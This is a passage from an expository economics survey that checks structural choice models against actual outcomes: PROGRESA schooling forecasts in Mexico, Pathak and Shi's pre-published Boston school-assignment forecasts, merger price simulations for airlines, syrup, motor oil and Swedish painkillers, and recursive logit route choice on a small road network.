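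They checked this explanation using households headed by single women, who had no husband to bargain with. The estimated curve was stable before and after the program in these households, but it changed substantially among recipients as a whole. The program also offered mothers nutrition classes, which could have changed what they bought, but the classes should have affected single women too. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the cities did not introduce the program at random and changes are harder to detect in a smaller group.

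A model of this kind could predict a grant's effect on schooling even if it failed to predict the effect on food. A family must send a child to school to get an attendance grant, whichever parent receives it, but can spend the money as it likes. Still, the Engel curve's failure makes it risky to use the schooling models to predict what would happen if the government paid fathers instead of mothers.

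### Moving the money to older children

Both teams used their models to design a better program. The experiment had tested only one schedule of payments, which paid for several grades that nearly all children already attended. Todd and Wolpin's redesign starts payments in sixth grade, the last year of primary school, and makes them 43% larger than the original ones (their later survey gives about 45%), at about the same cost per family. The model predicts that average schooling would rise by a further 0.14 years for girls and 0.11 for boys, and that the share finishing ninth grade would rise by 3 to 4 percentage points, but that slightly fewer children would finish sixth grade.

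According to the model, removing the grants for young children without raising the later payments would reduce the program's gain in schooling by about 30%, because the extra income helps families keep older siblings in school. Removing them would make no difference in families with only one child.

Attanasio and colleagues predicted that a similar redesign could nearly double the program's effect on attendance among older boys. Their model leaves out interactions between siblings, so it cannot capture this loss. They also warn that the redesign would cut early grants that may improve young children's nutrition, and would give less to families whose older children leave school anyway. By 2010 the Mexican government was piloting two versions of the program with no primary-school grants and larger secondary-school ones.

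In their survey, Todd and Wolpin report an observation by the economists Isaiah Andrews, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro that the basic recommendation, to pay more for older children, does not require a preference model, because the experiment had already shown small effects at young ages and larger ones later. Todd and Wolpin respond that the experiment does not show how older children would react to larger payments, which determines how much the change would achieve. Their own model overstated boys' response to the original payments, so it may also overstate the gain from larger ones. Adopting the change would also mean relying on the model's predictions for a payment schedule different from the only one tested.

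The forecasts hold children's wages fixed, but a program that takes many children out of work can raise the wages of those who remain. Attanasio and colleagues estimate that PROGRESA raised boys' wages by about 6%. Todd and Wolpin simulated a 25% rise and found that girls would keep 85% of their schooling gain and boys 69%.

### Half a year of schooling

Todd and Wolpin predicted that both girls and boys would complete 0.54 more years of school by age 16 if their families had access to the program throughout the marriage. Without the program, their model predicted an average of 6.29 years for girls and 6.42 for boys, almost exactly what young people aged 16 to 20 had completed in 1997. But it underestimated the share of children who would finish ninth grade, predicting about a fifth when nearly a third had done so.

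Other estimates made at the time also suggested a gain of about half a year of schooling, but they too were projected from short-term results. The experiment could not test the long-term forecast directly because the control villages joined the program so soon. In *Prospering through Prospera*, Behrman, Parker and colleagues (2024) estimated that the original group, which had received grants for about a year and a half longer, later had about 0.2 more years of schooling than the control group. This difference is compatible with a larger gain from many years of grants but cannot confirm its size.

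A similar program in Nicaragua allows a comparison over a longer period. Ten years after its randomized introduction, boys had completed about half a grade more of school. This is close to the forecast for Mexico, though the two countries have different schools and wages.

Behrman and colleagues applied a model of schooling and test scores to Mexican school records from a later period, when the program was called Prospera. They found that the program reduced dropout in grades seven to nine. They report the reduction as 0.06 to 0.09 percentage points, which almost certainly means 6 to 9 points. Todd and Wolpin had predicted a rise of 5 to 6 points in the share finishing ninth grade, a related but different measure. Behrman and colleagues also estimate that by ninth grade, recipients' mathematics scores had risen by 0.21 standard deviations and their Spanish scores by 0.04.

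Susan Parker and Tom Vogl (2023) also found that the program increased schooling. Behrman and colleagues cite Parker and Vogl's study as evidence that the program raised girls' secondary school enrollment more than boys', although other studies, including Behrman and colleagues' own, found similar effects for both. If the difference is real, Todd and Wolpin's long-term forecast of equal gains has the same weakness as their short-term forecast, which predicted similar responses from boys and girls.

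## School choice in Boston: forecasts published before the reform

Todd and Wolpin tested their schooling model after the Mexican government had run its experiment. In January 2014, just before Boston families applied to public schools under new admissions rules, the economist Parag Pathak and the operations researcher Peng Shi predicted the reform's effects in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (Pathak and Shi 2014). They later compared their predictions with what happened. Their choice models beat a simple rule of thumb in one of the two grades they studied but not in the other. The figures below come mainly from *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (Pathak and Shi 2018), a working version of an article published in 2021.

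### A new list of schools for every family

From 1988 to 2013, Boston had three school zones, each with roughly 25 to 30 elementary schools. A family could apply to any school in its zone, any school within a mile of home and a few citywide schools. Mayor Thomas Menino wanted children to attend schools closer to home, partly to reduce the cost of busing. In 2013 city officials compared several plans using an earlier report, in which Pathak and Shi predicted each plan's effects with a logit model.

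The city chose a plan that gives each address its own list of schools. The school district had sorted its schools into tiers by test scores. The list includes every school within a mile, the two closest in Tier 1, the four closest in Tiers 1 and 2, and some others.

Children can enter at K1, an optional kindergarten year, or at K2, when compulsory schooling begins. For a typical K1 applicant, the reform added three schools to the list, removed sixteen and kept nine. The change was about as large for K2 applicants.

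The reform affected families' favorite schools less than these numbers suggest. Among the schools that K1 applicants ranked first under the old plan, 84% would still have been on their lists under the new one, and 93% of the schools they ranked first under the new plan would have been available to them under the old one.

Boston was also an easier test than BART because the schools the reform newly offered to some families had long been open to others. The logit model includes a general level of appeal for each school, which Pathak and Shi could estimate from families who could already choose it. In an earlier version of the study, Pathak and Shi (2017) called the setting ideal in many respects for this kind of model.

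### When a ranking reveals a preference

Boston families submit a ranked list of schools, but the list shows their true preferences only if they have no reason to misstate them. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, describe inferring true preferences from submitted rankings as a central challenge in school choice research.

Suppose a family prefers popular school A to school B. Under a method called immediate acceptance, which Boston used until 2005, schools first give seats to children who ranked them first, and those decisions are final. If the family ranks A first and does not get a seat, B may already be full. A cautious family might therefore rank B first, and a researcher who took that ranking at face value would wrongly conclude that the family preferred B.

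Boston's current method, deferred acceptance, removes this risk:

1. Each child applies to the first school on the family's list. If a school has too many applicants, it provisionally keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Children already at the school come first, then those with older siblings there, and a lottery breaks ties.
2. Each rejected child applies to the next school on the list. That school compares the new applicants with those it has provisionally kept, and may now reject some of the earlier ones.
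3. The process repeats until no rejected child has another school to try.

If school A rejects a child, the child has the same chance at school B as if the family had ranked B first, so the family loses nothing by ranking A first. Economists call such a system strategy-proof because no one can do better by misstating their preferences.

Families may not understand this, although the district's guide told them to list schools in their true order of preference. Pathak and Shi also found that children often enrolled in schools that their families could have ranked but didn't. Some parents apparently listed only a few schools because they felt sure of getting in. The order in which families ranked schools is therefore better evidence of their preferences than which schools they left out.

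### Three ways to predict a ranking

The logit model treats each ranking as a series of choices in which the family repeatedly picks its favorite of the remaining schools. The value of a school depends on its general appeal, its distance from home, whether the child or a sibling already attends, and, for a child learning English, whether it has a suitable program. The weights on distance, test scores and the school's racial makeup vary with the family's race and neighborhood income. In a simpler version fitted to the 2012 rankings, having a sibling at a school was worth about 5.4 extra miles of travel.

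The second model is a mixed logit, with varying tastes for distance, test scores and some other features.

The third is a rule of thumb that uses no estimated preferences. It assumes that every family ranks a child's current school first, then a sibling's school. English learners next rank programs designed for them. Families rank the remaining schools by tier, best first, and within each tier by distance, closest first. School officials had used similar reasoning in their own analysis, so the rule is a natural baseline forecast.

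Pathak and Shi used each method to predict three outcomes for each grade in each of 14 neighborhoods:

- **Access to good schools:** the average chance that a child would get into a Tier 1 or Tier 2 school if the family ranked all such schools on its list first.
- **Distance:** the average walking distance from home to the assigned school.
- **Unassigned children:** the number without a school after the main round of admissions.

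These outcomes depend on everyone's choices, because children compete for the same seats. For each forecast, the researchers simulated the applicants, their rankings and the lottery 1,000 times and ran the assignment method each time. The middle 95% of the results formed the prediction interval.

### Why they published first

A researcher who holds out data can still try several models and report the one that best matches the outcome. Even one who never looks at those data may have heard how the reform went and adjusted the model to fit. Publishing the forecasts before the reform prevents both. The well-known BART figure was not published in advance.

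Pathak and Shi also published the predictions of their baseline, a rule of thumb, alongside their own, so they could not later switch to a baseline that was easier to beat.

The mixed logit was the one exception. It took too long to compute, so in January 2014 the researchers published only its specification, and they added its forecasts a year later. Publishing the specification first left little room to adjust the model, but the forecasts did not predate the reform.

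They had also tested all three methods by using data up to 2012 to predict 2013, when the rules did not change. Only about 70% of outcomes fell inside the logit models' 95% intervals, and fewer than 40% fell inside the rule of thumb's. Part of the difficulty is that access can change abruptly. In 2013 a good school in one zone had spare K1 seats, so any child in that zone could have gotten into a good school. The logit had predicted that all the good schools would fill up and that access in the zone's neighborhoods would be only 65% to 70%.

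After this back-test, Pathak and Shi expected the choice models to beat the rule of thumb in both grades, but with larger errors than the intervals implied.

### The forecasts and the outcomes

The table shows the typical error per neighborhood, calculated by squaring the 14 errors, averaging them and taking the square root. The percentages in parentheses are the share of neighborhoods where the outcome fell inside the 95% interval.

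| | Rule of thumb | Logit | Mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access, K1 (percentage points) | 26 (14%) | 13 (71%) | 13 (79%) |
| Access, K2 (percentage points) | 13 (86%) | 15 (36%) | 14 (36%) |
| Distance, K1 (miles) | 0.34 (50%) | 0.19 (57%) | 0.19 (57%) |
| Distance, K2 (miles) | 0.14 (71%) | 0.13 (71%) | 0.14 (71%) |
| Unassigned, K1 (children) | 30 (57%) | 22 (86%) | 21 (86%) |
| Unassigned, K2 (children) | 34 (43%) | 41 (14%) | 40 (14%) |

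In K1 both choice models beat the rule of thumb on every outcome. In K2 the rule did slightly better on access and clearly better on unassigned children, and the three methods were about equal on distance. Averaged over the six rows, 56% of outcomes fell inside the logit's intervals and 54% inside the rule's.

The error for unassigned K2 children mattered most to the district, which by law had to find a place for every K2 applicant. Because the logit had predicted fewer than 11 unassigned children in 13 of the 14 neighborhoods, a typical error of 41 must mean that far more children than predicted went without a place in the main round.

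The "actual" outcomes are partly simulated. Pathak and Shi ran the families' real rankings and lottery numbers through the assignment method but kept the number of seats at each school at its 2013 level. The test therefore leaves out errors from changes in seat numbers, which a district would also have to predict.

### The wrong applicants

A forecast of unassigned children needs to start with the right number of applicants. Pathak and Shi projected the applicants from the previous four years and made three large errors:

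- They expected 1,482 children already in the school system to continue into K2, but 2,051 did. They had misunderstood how the district recorded these children's programs, which they think they could have foreseen.
- They expected 2,652 new applicants for K1 and 2,196 for K2, but only 2,313 and 1,875 applied. Applications had been rising in earlier years.
- They expected 31% of K2 applicants to be English learners, but only 15% were. A separate office had changed the language test that determines who qualifies.

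The researchers then repeated the forecasts with the actual 2014 applicants, keeping the preferences they had estimated from 2013 data. They also refitted the logit to the 2014 rankings to see how much better it would do with up-to-date preferences.

| With the actual applicants | Rule of thumb | Logit, 2013 preferences | Logit, 2014 preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access, K1 (percentage points) | 22 (7%) | 5 (64%) | 7 |
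| Access, K2 (percentage points) | 22 (0%) | 12 (79%) | 13 |
| Distance, K1 (miles) | 0.21 (43%) | 0.15 (57%) | 0.16 |
| Distance, K2 (miles) | 0.15 (14%) | 0.08 (57%) | 0.07 |
| Unassigned, K1 (children) | 8 (50%) | 7 (79%) | 7 |
| Unassigned, K2 (children) | 15 (21%) | 14 (36%) | 14 |

The logit now beat the rule of thumb on every outcome in both grades, though its advantage in predicting the number of unassigned children was only one child per neighborhood. Predicting that number depended much more on knowing who would apply than on their preferences. When Pathak and Shi instead used new applicants' actual rankings but kept the forecast number of applicants, the error for K1 was 22 children, the same as in the original forecast.

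Correcting the applicant forecast made the rule of thumb worse at predicting K2 access. Its error rose from 13 to 22 points, and its intervals no longer contained the outcome in any neighborhood. The rule had looked good because two errors offset each other. It assumes that most new families compete for the highest-tier schools, so it exaggerates how hard those schools are to get into. The original applicant forecast had probably made them look too easy to get into, because it missed hundreds of continuing children with priority for seats.

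The distinction between preferences and auxiliary inputs depends partly on which options the model includes. New applications may have fallen because Boston had fewer young children, which has nothing to do with preferences. But more families may also have chosen charter schools, private schools or other districts. In a model that included those options, failing to predict this shift would be an error about preferences. Pathak and Shi did not have the data to distinguish these explanations.

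### How stable were the preferences?

Refitting the logit to the 2014 rankings barely changed its accuracy and made its predictions of access slightly worse. In the 2017 version of the study, Pathak and Shi concluded that the models were "indeed 'structural'". In the abstract of the published version (Pathak and Shi 2021), they make the more modest claim that the models capture "stable components" of families' preferences.

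The evidence fits the more modest claim better, because some estimated weights changed considerably. Between 2013 and 2014, the basic weight on each mile of distance went from −0.40 to −0.56, while the bonus for living within a school's one-mile "walk zone" fell from 0.40 to 0.13. The reform had abolished walk-zone children's priority for half of each school's seats. Some families may have ranked nearby schools higher because of that priority, even though doing so did not help them. The two changes may also partly offset each other, since both weights measure how much families value a nearby school.

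A stable forecast also does not show that the model describes preferences correctly. Refitting cannot fix an error in the model's form, such as a missing variable, so a faulty model can predict with the same accuracy using old and new weights.

For example, the simulations assumed that every family ranked ten schools, although the average list in the 2013 data had about four. Using the actual length of each list as well as the refitted preferences reduced the error for K2 access from 13 points to 7, and for K1 from 7 to 3. Pathak and Shi say this assumption was not of first-order importance because correcting it didn't improve every outcome, but it reduced the error for access far more than updating the preferences did.

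The rankings provide a more direct test because they don't depend on competition for seats. With the actual applicants, the logit's prediction of a K1 family's first choice was wrong 54% of the time, compared with 59% for the rule of thumb and 93% for random guessing. In K2, where many children stay at their school, the logit was wrong 32% of the time and the rule of thumb 33%.

The logit was much better than the rule of thumb at predicting how many families would choose each school. On average, 20% of its predicted K1 first choices in each neighborhood would have to be moved to a different school to match the actual totals. The figure for the rule of thumb was 41%, because it often predicts the same school for similar neighbors. Refitting the logit reduced its figure only to 18%. As with BART, the model predicted totals better than individual choices.

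The mixed logit did no better than the ordinary logit. Pathak and Shi suggest this is because they had unusually detailed data, including the walking distance from each home to each school. With less detail, hidden differences in taste might matter more.

The reform also introduced a website that showed each school's tier, which could have led parents to favor Tier 1 schools. The rule of thumb predicted that more than half of families would rank a Tier 1 school first, but fewer than 35% did. In K1 the share was no higher than the logit had predicted, and in K2 it was only a few percentage points higher. So displaying the tiers seems to have had little effect, at least in the first year.

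### Would better forecasts have changed the plan?

City officials needed to know which plan was best, and a forecast can be inaccurate but still rank the plans correctly. Pathak and Shi therefore compared eight plans, including the old one, on all three outcomes in every neighborhood. Boston adopted only one plan, so they had no results for the others and instead used the logit with 2014 preferences and 2014 applicants as their reference. They then counted how often other forecasts reversed its ranking of two plans.

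The logit reversed 5% of the comparisons when it used 2013 preferences and the actual 2014 applicants. It reversed 16% when it used 2013 applicants as well, which is closer to the information officials had. The rule of thumb reversed 32%.

The logit with 2013 data predicted 96% access to K1 in the Allston-Brighton neighborhood under the chosen plan, higher than under the plans with 6, 9, 11 or 23 zones. The reference forecast was 78%, lower than under any of the other four. Pathak and Shi conclude that Boston might have chosen differently with a better forecast of who would apply.

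They also argue that the logit was more useful than the rule of thumb because it reversed half as many comparisons. But this test favors the logit, since the reference is itself a logit forecast. If families would have chosen differently under the other plans than the logit predicted, the reference would be wrong too.

For researchers, the Boston results are good evidence that preferences estimated under one list of schools can predict choices from another. But an official deciding in 2013 did not have data on the 2014 applicants, and in the forecasts published without those data, the choice models did not reliably beat a simple rule of thumb. Pathak and Shi recommend repeating such forecasts under a range of assumptions about the applicants and checking whether the conclusions hold. The rule of thumb is also only one possible baseline. They did not report a forecast of no change, and a better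 simple rule might have beaten the logit more often.

### Later tests

Much of the later work on school choice tests models under unchanged rules. *Contextual Stochastic Optimization for School Desegregation Policymaking* (2024) reports 74% accuracy in predicting the school choices of students left out of the estimation. *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (2026) simulates preferences from published totals for New York and Chile. For New York, it predicts the share of students who get one of their top three choices with an average error of 5.6 percentage points across 32 districts. The paper reports an average error of 6.6 points for Chile.

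An experiment with private school vouchers in rural India provides a stronger test. Researchers randomly chose which local markets would have the program and which students in those markets would be offered a voucher. In *Experimentally Validating Welfare Evaluation of School Vouchers*, Arcidiacono, Muralidharan and colleagues (2021) estimated families' preferences using only the markets without vouchers. Like Pathak and Shi, they published their predictions before examining the results. They predicted that the average benefit to students whom the voucher drew into private school would be worth more than four times a year's tuition.

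*Experimentally Validating Welfare Evaluation of School Vouchers*, a follow-up by Arcidiacono, Muralidharan and Singleton (2024, revised September 2025), checked the models against data from the voucher markets. The version that accounted for families' limited ability to pay predicted behavior best, but even that version underestimated how many families would accept a voucher.

The experiment suggests two reasons. The offer led families to search for schools, so some may have discovered new options. Private schools also used part of the voucher money to attract students. A model fitted to families without vouchers could estimate their preferences correctly and still miss both responses. Missing the schools' response is a problem for any forecast that depends on sellers' behavior as well as buyers' preferences, including forecasts of prices after a merger.

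## Company mergers: predicted and actual prices

When two competing companies plan to merge, a competition authority usually has to judge in advance whether prices will rise, because breaking up a merged company is costly. Economists can help by simulating the merger. They estimate buyers' preferences from past sales, then calculate the prices that the merged company and its rivals would choose. The forecast can therefore be wrong if the model misrepresents either buyers' preferences or how companies behave.

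### How a merger simulation works

Chiang, Collison and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI*, describe the standard method in three steps:

1. Estimate how buyers choose among the products, using sales and prices from before the merger.
2. Infer each product's cost. The usual assumption, called Bertrand competition, is that each company had set the prices that earned it the most profit, given its rivals' prices. A given price is the most profitable one only at a particular cost, so the price reveals the cost.
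3. Give the merged company control of both sets of products, and solve for new prices at which no company would gain by changing its own.

Suppose two bakeries each sell 100 cakes a week at $10, and either would lose 20 buyers by charging $1 more. At the most profitable price, a tiny increase gains as much from the buyers who stay as it loses from those who leave:

$$q=b\,(p-c)$$

Here *q* is the number of cakes sold, *b* the number of buyers lost per dollar of price increase, *p* the price and *c* the cost of a cake. If *q* is 100, *b* is 20 and *p* is $10, then *c* must be $5.

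If the bakeries merge, some of the buyers who leave one will go to the other, and the company will still earn a profit on them. If *d* buyers switch in this way for each dollar, the condition becomes

$$q+d\,(p-c)=b\,(p-c)$$

When both prices rise together, each bakery loses only *b* − *d* buyers per dollar. The table gives the solution for three values of *d*, assuming *b* and *d* stay the same at every price.

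| Buyers who switch to the other bakery, out of 20 lost | Price after the merger | Rise | Cost saving per cake that would cancel the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | 0% | – |
| 5 | $10.83 | 8% | $1.67 |
| 10 | $12.50 | 25% | $5.00 |

The closer substitutes the cakes are, the more the merged company gains by raising prices. The value of *d* has to come from the preference model, and an ordinary logit can get it badly wrong because, under IIA, lost buyers switch to the other products in proportion to those products' market shares.

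The forecast also depends on how the bakeries set prices before the merger. Suppose that 5 of the 20 buyers switch, but the owners had already been setting prices together. Then $10 was already the best joint price, and the inferred cost is $3.33 instead of $5. The predicted price rise is zero, compared with 8% if the owners had set prices separately, even though buyers' preferences are the same in both cases.

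### Airlines, motor oil and syrup

Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, simulated five American airline mergers from the 1980s and found that the standard method did not generally forecast fares accurately. According to the summary in Weinberg and Hosken (2008), *Using Mergers to Test a Model of Oligopoly*, fares rose by between 7% and 30%, and the forecasts missed by an average of 11 percentage points with a nested logit and 9 with a more flexible choice model. The simulations correctly predicted that every merger would raise fares, but they poorly predicted which mergers would raise them the most. Northwest's purchase of Republic had the largest predicted rise but the smallest actual one, while Continental's purchase of People Express raised fares the most despite having one of the smallest predicted rises.

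Peters then used post-merger data to look for the cause of the prediction errors and concluded that airlines' departures from the assumed pricing behavior played an important role. An earlier version of *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, which covered six mergers, attributed most of the remaining error to changes in either costs or the way airlines competed.

Weinberg and Hosken chose two mergers that looked easier to predict. In 1997 the owner of Mrs. Butterworth's breakfast syrup bought Log Cabin, leaving two national brands instead of three. In 1998 Pennzoil bought Quaker State, a rival brand of motor oil. Both markets were mature, with familiar products and no important new competitors.

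The researchers fitted three models of demand to sales before each merger. The first was a logit. In the second, sales change in a straight line with prices, as in the bakery example. The third, called the "almost ideal demand system", relates each brand's share of spending to the logarithm of every brand's price. The table gives the percentage change in price for each brand. The researchers measured the actual change in two ways, relative to store brands and relative to the brand's own earlier price.

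| Brand | Actual, relative to store brands | Actual, before and after | Almost ideal | Straight line | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennzoil | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Quaker State | 7.7 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Log Cabin | 1.4 | 2.7 | 23.5 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| Mrs. Butterworth | −2.1 | −0.7 | 21.6 | 4.4 | 7.6 |

The almost ideal demand system predicted prices accurately for motor oil but was far off for syrup. An authority that blocked any merger predicted to raise a brand's price by more than 5% would have blocked both mergers if it had used that model, and neither if it had used the straight-line model. With the logit model, it would have blocked the syrup merger, which had no significant effect on prices, and allowed the oil merger, which raised them.

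Weinberg and Hosken checked several possible causes of the error. Refitting the almost ideal system to sales after the merger lowered the predicted price increases for syrup only to 20% and 16%, so a change in demand explained little of the error. A fall in costs could have kept syrup prices down, but costs would have had to fall by 22% to 24% to explain the gap between that model's forecasts and actual prices. Weinberg and Hosken found this implausible for a product made of little more than corn syrup and artificial flavoring.

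They found no single obvious cause, but their other checks make it hard to rule out the preference models. The logit needs an assumption about how much syrup people might buy in total. At one serving per person per month, the predicted rises were 6% and 7%, but at one serving a day they were only 0.2%. The almost ideal system needs an assumption about how much total syrup sales fall when all the prices rise. Doubling that response cut the predicted rises from more than 20% to about 6%. The forecasts therefore depended heavily on assumptions about how readily people would give up syrup or replace it with something like jam. The published version, Weinberg and Hosken (2013), *Evidence on the Accuracy of Merger Simulations*, likewise concludes that the simulations overstated the price effects of one merger and understated those of the other.

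Misestimated preferences are an even more likely cause of the forecast error in Weinberg (2010), *More Evidence on the Performance of Merger Simulations*. In 1997 Procter & Gamble, which made Always pads, bought the maker of Tampax tampons. Weinberg's models predicted that both prices would rise by about 1%, but relative to store brands, Always rose by 8% and Tampax by 5%. Weinberg's estimate of how strongly people prefer to switch within a group, such as from one tampon to another, was 1.09. The nested logit allows at most 1, so Weinberg set it to 0.95. At that value, few people in the model switch between pads and tampons, which tends to make the predicted price rise small. However, an ordinary logit without these groups also predicted a rise of about 1%.

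### Angrist and Pischke's challenge

In 2010 the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke used merger analysis to criticize how economists study industries. Björnerstedt and Verboven recount the dispute in *Does Merger Simulation Work?* (2013). Angrist and Pischke argued that labor and development economists had made progress by using experiment-like comparisons to measure the effects of actual policies and events. They suggested studying mergers the same way, without the "elaborate superstructure" of a simulation. At a minimum, they wanted evidence that simulations predict reasonably well.

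Aviv Nevo and Michael Whinston replied that such comparisons are useful for measuring the effects of past mergers, but that an authority has to judge a merger before it happens. If no closely comparable merger has taken place in the same or a related market, past effects offer little guidance, and a model of buyers and sellers may do better. Both sides wanted more studies of what happened after mergers.

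Nevo and Whinston correctly argued that a competition authority needs some way to extrapolate when no comparable merger exists. But a simulation used for this can still be inaccurate, and the syrup results show why Angrist and Pischke wanted evidence that simulations predict prices accurately.

### Painkillers in Sweden

Björnerstedt and Verboven had made their own forecast before the outcome was known. In 2008 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) announced that it would buy AstraZeneca Tika, the only other company selling nonprescription paracetamol (acetaminophen) in Sweden. At the competition authority's request, Björnerstedt and Verboven fitted nested logit models to sales from 1995 to 2008. The models allowed buyers to switch more readily between two paracetamol tablets than from paracetamol to ibuprofen or aspirin.

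The predicted change in paracetamol prices ranged from a fall of 0.1% to a rise of 34% across eight scenarios. The smaller changes came from scenarios in which the merger cut costs by a quarter. With no cost savings and ordinary competition, the predicted rise was 34% in a demand model where each purchase was a fixed amount of money and 13% in one where it was a fixed number of tablets. In the second model, buyers become more sensitive to price as prices rise, which discourages large increases. The researchers preferred the first model partly because it implied profit margins of 49%, broadly in line with the companies' own cost data, while the second implied only 16%.

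The authority approved the merger in April 2009, partly because it expected the upcoming end of Sweden's state pharmacy monopoly to bring in new competitors, but few came. The table compares the preferred forecast with what happened over the next two years.

| | Predicted price change | Actual price change | Predicted change in market share (points) | Actual change in market share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
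| Paracetamol | +34% | +42% | −7.1 | −3.3 |
| Ibuprofen | +1% | 0% | +3.7 | +5.0 |
| Aspirin | +1% | +11% | +3.3 | −1.6 |

This forecast was much better than a forecast of no change, and the authority could have used it to anticipate a large rise. But errors in opposite directions offset each other in the average for paracetamol. The model predicted a 21% rise in AstraZeneca Tika's prices, which rose by 43%, and a 60% rise in GSK's, which rose by 46%.

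Pack sizes changed at the same time. Sweden's medical products agency had ordered smaller packs, and the merged company cut its packs from 30 tablets to 20 while barely lowering the price per pack. Smaller packs cost more per tablet to produce, but Björnerstedt and Verboven doubt that this explains much of the rise, because aspirin makers also had to shrink their packs and raised prices far less. In the published article, Björnerstedt and Verboven (2016) consider higher costs and partial collusion as explanations for the model's errors. Collusion could explain why aspirin prices rose even though the model predicted almost no response from rivals.

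The market shares suggest that the estimated preferences may also be wrong. Paracetamol's price rose more than predicted, yet its market share fell by less than half the predicted amount. Buyers may have been more attached to paracetamol than estimated, which would also have made a larger price rise profitable. Aspirin prices rose too, which probably explains part of the difference because it gave paracetamol buyers less reason to switch.

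### A test on 101 mergers

Studies of one or two mergers can't show how often simulations work. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues (2026) compared predicted and actual price changes for 101 mergers between makers of packaged consumer goods. The predicted changes were typically larger than the actual ones, but the simulations were better at identifying the mergers with large price changes than either rules based on market structure or simpler approximations of a merger's effect.

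The sample contains only mergers that went ahead. Authorities may have allowed some of them despite a large predicted price rise because other evidence suggested that prices would stay low. This could make simulations appear to overpredict price rises more than they would across all proposed mergers.

A forecast of no price change is hard to beat on average in this industry. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023), in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, estimate that mergers of such companies changed prices by an average of between −0.6% and 1.0%. But the effects had a standard deviation of at least 4 percentage points, so the average is a poor guide to any particular merger. These results partly support each side of the 2010 dispute. Simulations overstate price changes, as a skeptic might have feared, but they help identify harmful mergers, which an average of past effects cannot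 do.

### Which part of the model failed?

Chiang and colleagues studied the 2013 merger of American Airlines and US Airways on routes where the number of competing airlines fell from three to two. They estimated travelers' preferences with a nested logit model, then predicted fares by combining the same estimates with two different models of airline pricing. One made the standard assumption of Bertrand competition. The other was a neural network trained on earlier data to predict how fares varied with market shares, distance and other conditions.

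Comparing these routes with unaffected ones suggested that the merger raised fares by 2.9%. The standard simulation predicted an average rise of 6.7%, including rises of up to 40% on some routes where the two airlines already carried nearly all the passengers. The neural network predicted 2.2%, and its average squared error in predicting fares was more than 80% lower than the standard simulation's. The standard simulation's error came largely from its assumptions about the airlines, but someone who had seen only that forecast might have blamed the preference model.

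However, the better forecast does not prove that the estimated preferences were right. The network learns a single relationship that combines costs with pricing behavior, and it could also compensate for mistakes in those estimates. Chiang and colleagues call the application illustrative because it omits important features of the industry, such as how airlines adjust fares over time.

Researchers can check some parts of a simulation separately. Weinberg and Hosken cite Christian Rojas's study of a large increase in the American beer tax, which raised every brewer's costs without changing who owned which brand. Models that assumed brewers competed predicted the new prices well, but models that assumed collusion did not. Other researchers have compared inferred costs with direct measurements. The two were close in the sugar industry when the researchers assumed fairly competitive behavior,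 but in studies of whiskey and Californian electricity the inferred costs were too high on average.

A researcher could test the preferences by putting the actual post-merger prices into the demand model and predicting only what people would buy. Pathak and Shi did something similar in Boston when they replaced their forecast of the applicants with the actual applicants. For the Swedish painkillers, this would show whether the model could explain paracetamol's small loss of market share given the rise in aspirin prices.

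## Drivers' routes when the road network changes

A closed bridge or a new street seems a simpler test of a preference model than a merger, because merger forecasts depend on how companies set prices as well as on what buyers want, while most roads have no price. Researchers have fitted route models to taxi trips in Pittsburgh and Shanghai and to more than 100 million trips in Google Maps, but they tested these models on new trips over the same roads. A recent study of a real bridge collapse measured what drivers did but didn't test a route model.

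### A trip as a series of turns

A city has far too many routes for a researcher to list every complete route as an option in a logit model, and the estimates can depend on which ones the researcher leaves out. In 2013 Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlström proposed recursive logit, which models a driver's choices one turn at a time.

In this model, the driver's situation is the road segment they are on, and an action is a turn onto another segment. Each segment *s* has a reward *r*(*s*), which is negative because driving takes time and effort. A formula computes the reward from features of the segment, such as its travel time and road type. The trip ends at the destination, which has a value of zero. The value of being on any other segment is

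$$V(s)=\log\sum_{s'}e^{r(s')+V(s')}$$

where the sum runs over the segments *s′* that the driver can turn onto. This is the dynamic discrete choice equation with a discount factor of 1 and no uncertainty about where an action leads. The driver turns onto *s′* with probability $e^{r(s')+V(s')-V(s)}$. When these probabilities are multiplied along a route, the values in between cancel, which leaves

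$$P(\text{route})=\frac{e^{R(\text{route})}}{\sum_{\text{all routes}}e^{R}}$$

where *R* is the sum of the rewards along a route.

Recursive logit therefore gives the same answer as an ordinary logit over every possible route, which *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) illustrates on small networks. Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same formula. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of work up to August 2026, sets out the conditions under which the two methods coincide. One condition is that each segment reduces a route's utility by enough. The formula sums over all routes, including those that circle a block any number of times, and the sum becomes infinite if the reduction is too small.

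### Closing one of four links

Suppose drivers travel from a suburb to downtown on a network of four links. They can take a highway the whole way, which takes 10 minutes, or a local road to a junction, which takes 4 minutes. From the junction, they can take either a bridge (4 minutes) or a detour (12 minutes) to downtown. Each minute of driving has a reward of −0.25.

At the junction, the bridge has a value of −1 and the long way −3, so the value of reaching the junction is log(*e*⁻¹ + *e*⁻³), or −0.87. Adding the −1 for getting there gives the local road a value of −1.87, compared with −2.5 for the highway. Under the logit formula, 65% of drivers then take the local road, and 88% of those cross the bridge.

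When the bridge closes, the reward per minute stays the same, but the value of reaching the junction falls to −3 and the value of taking the local road falls to −4. Only 18% of drivers now take the local road.

| Route | Minutes | Share before | After closure, values recomputed | After closure, memorized turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local road and bridge | 8 | 57% | – | – |
| Local road and long way | 16 | 8% | 18% | 65% |
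| Highway | 10 | 35% | 82% | 35% |

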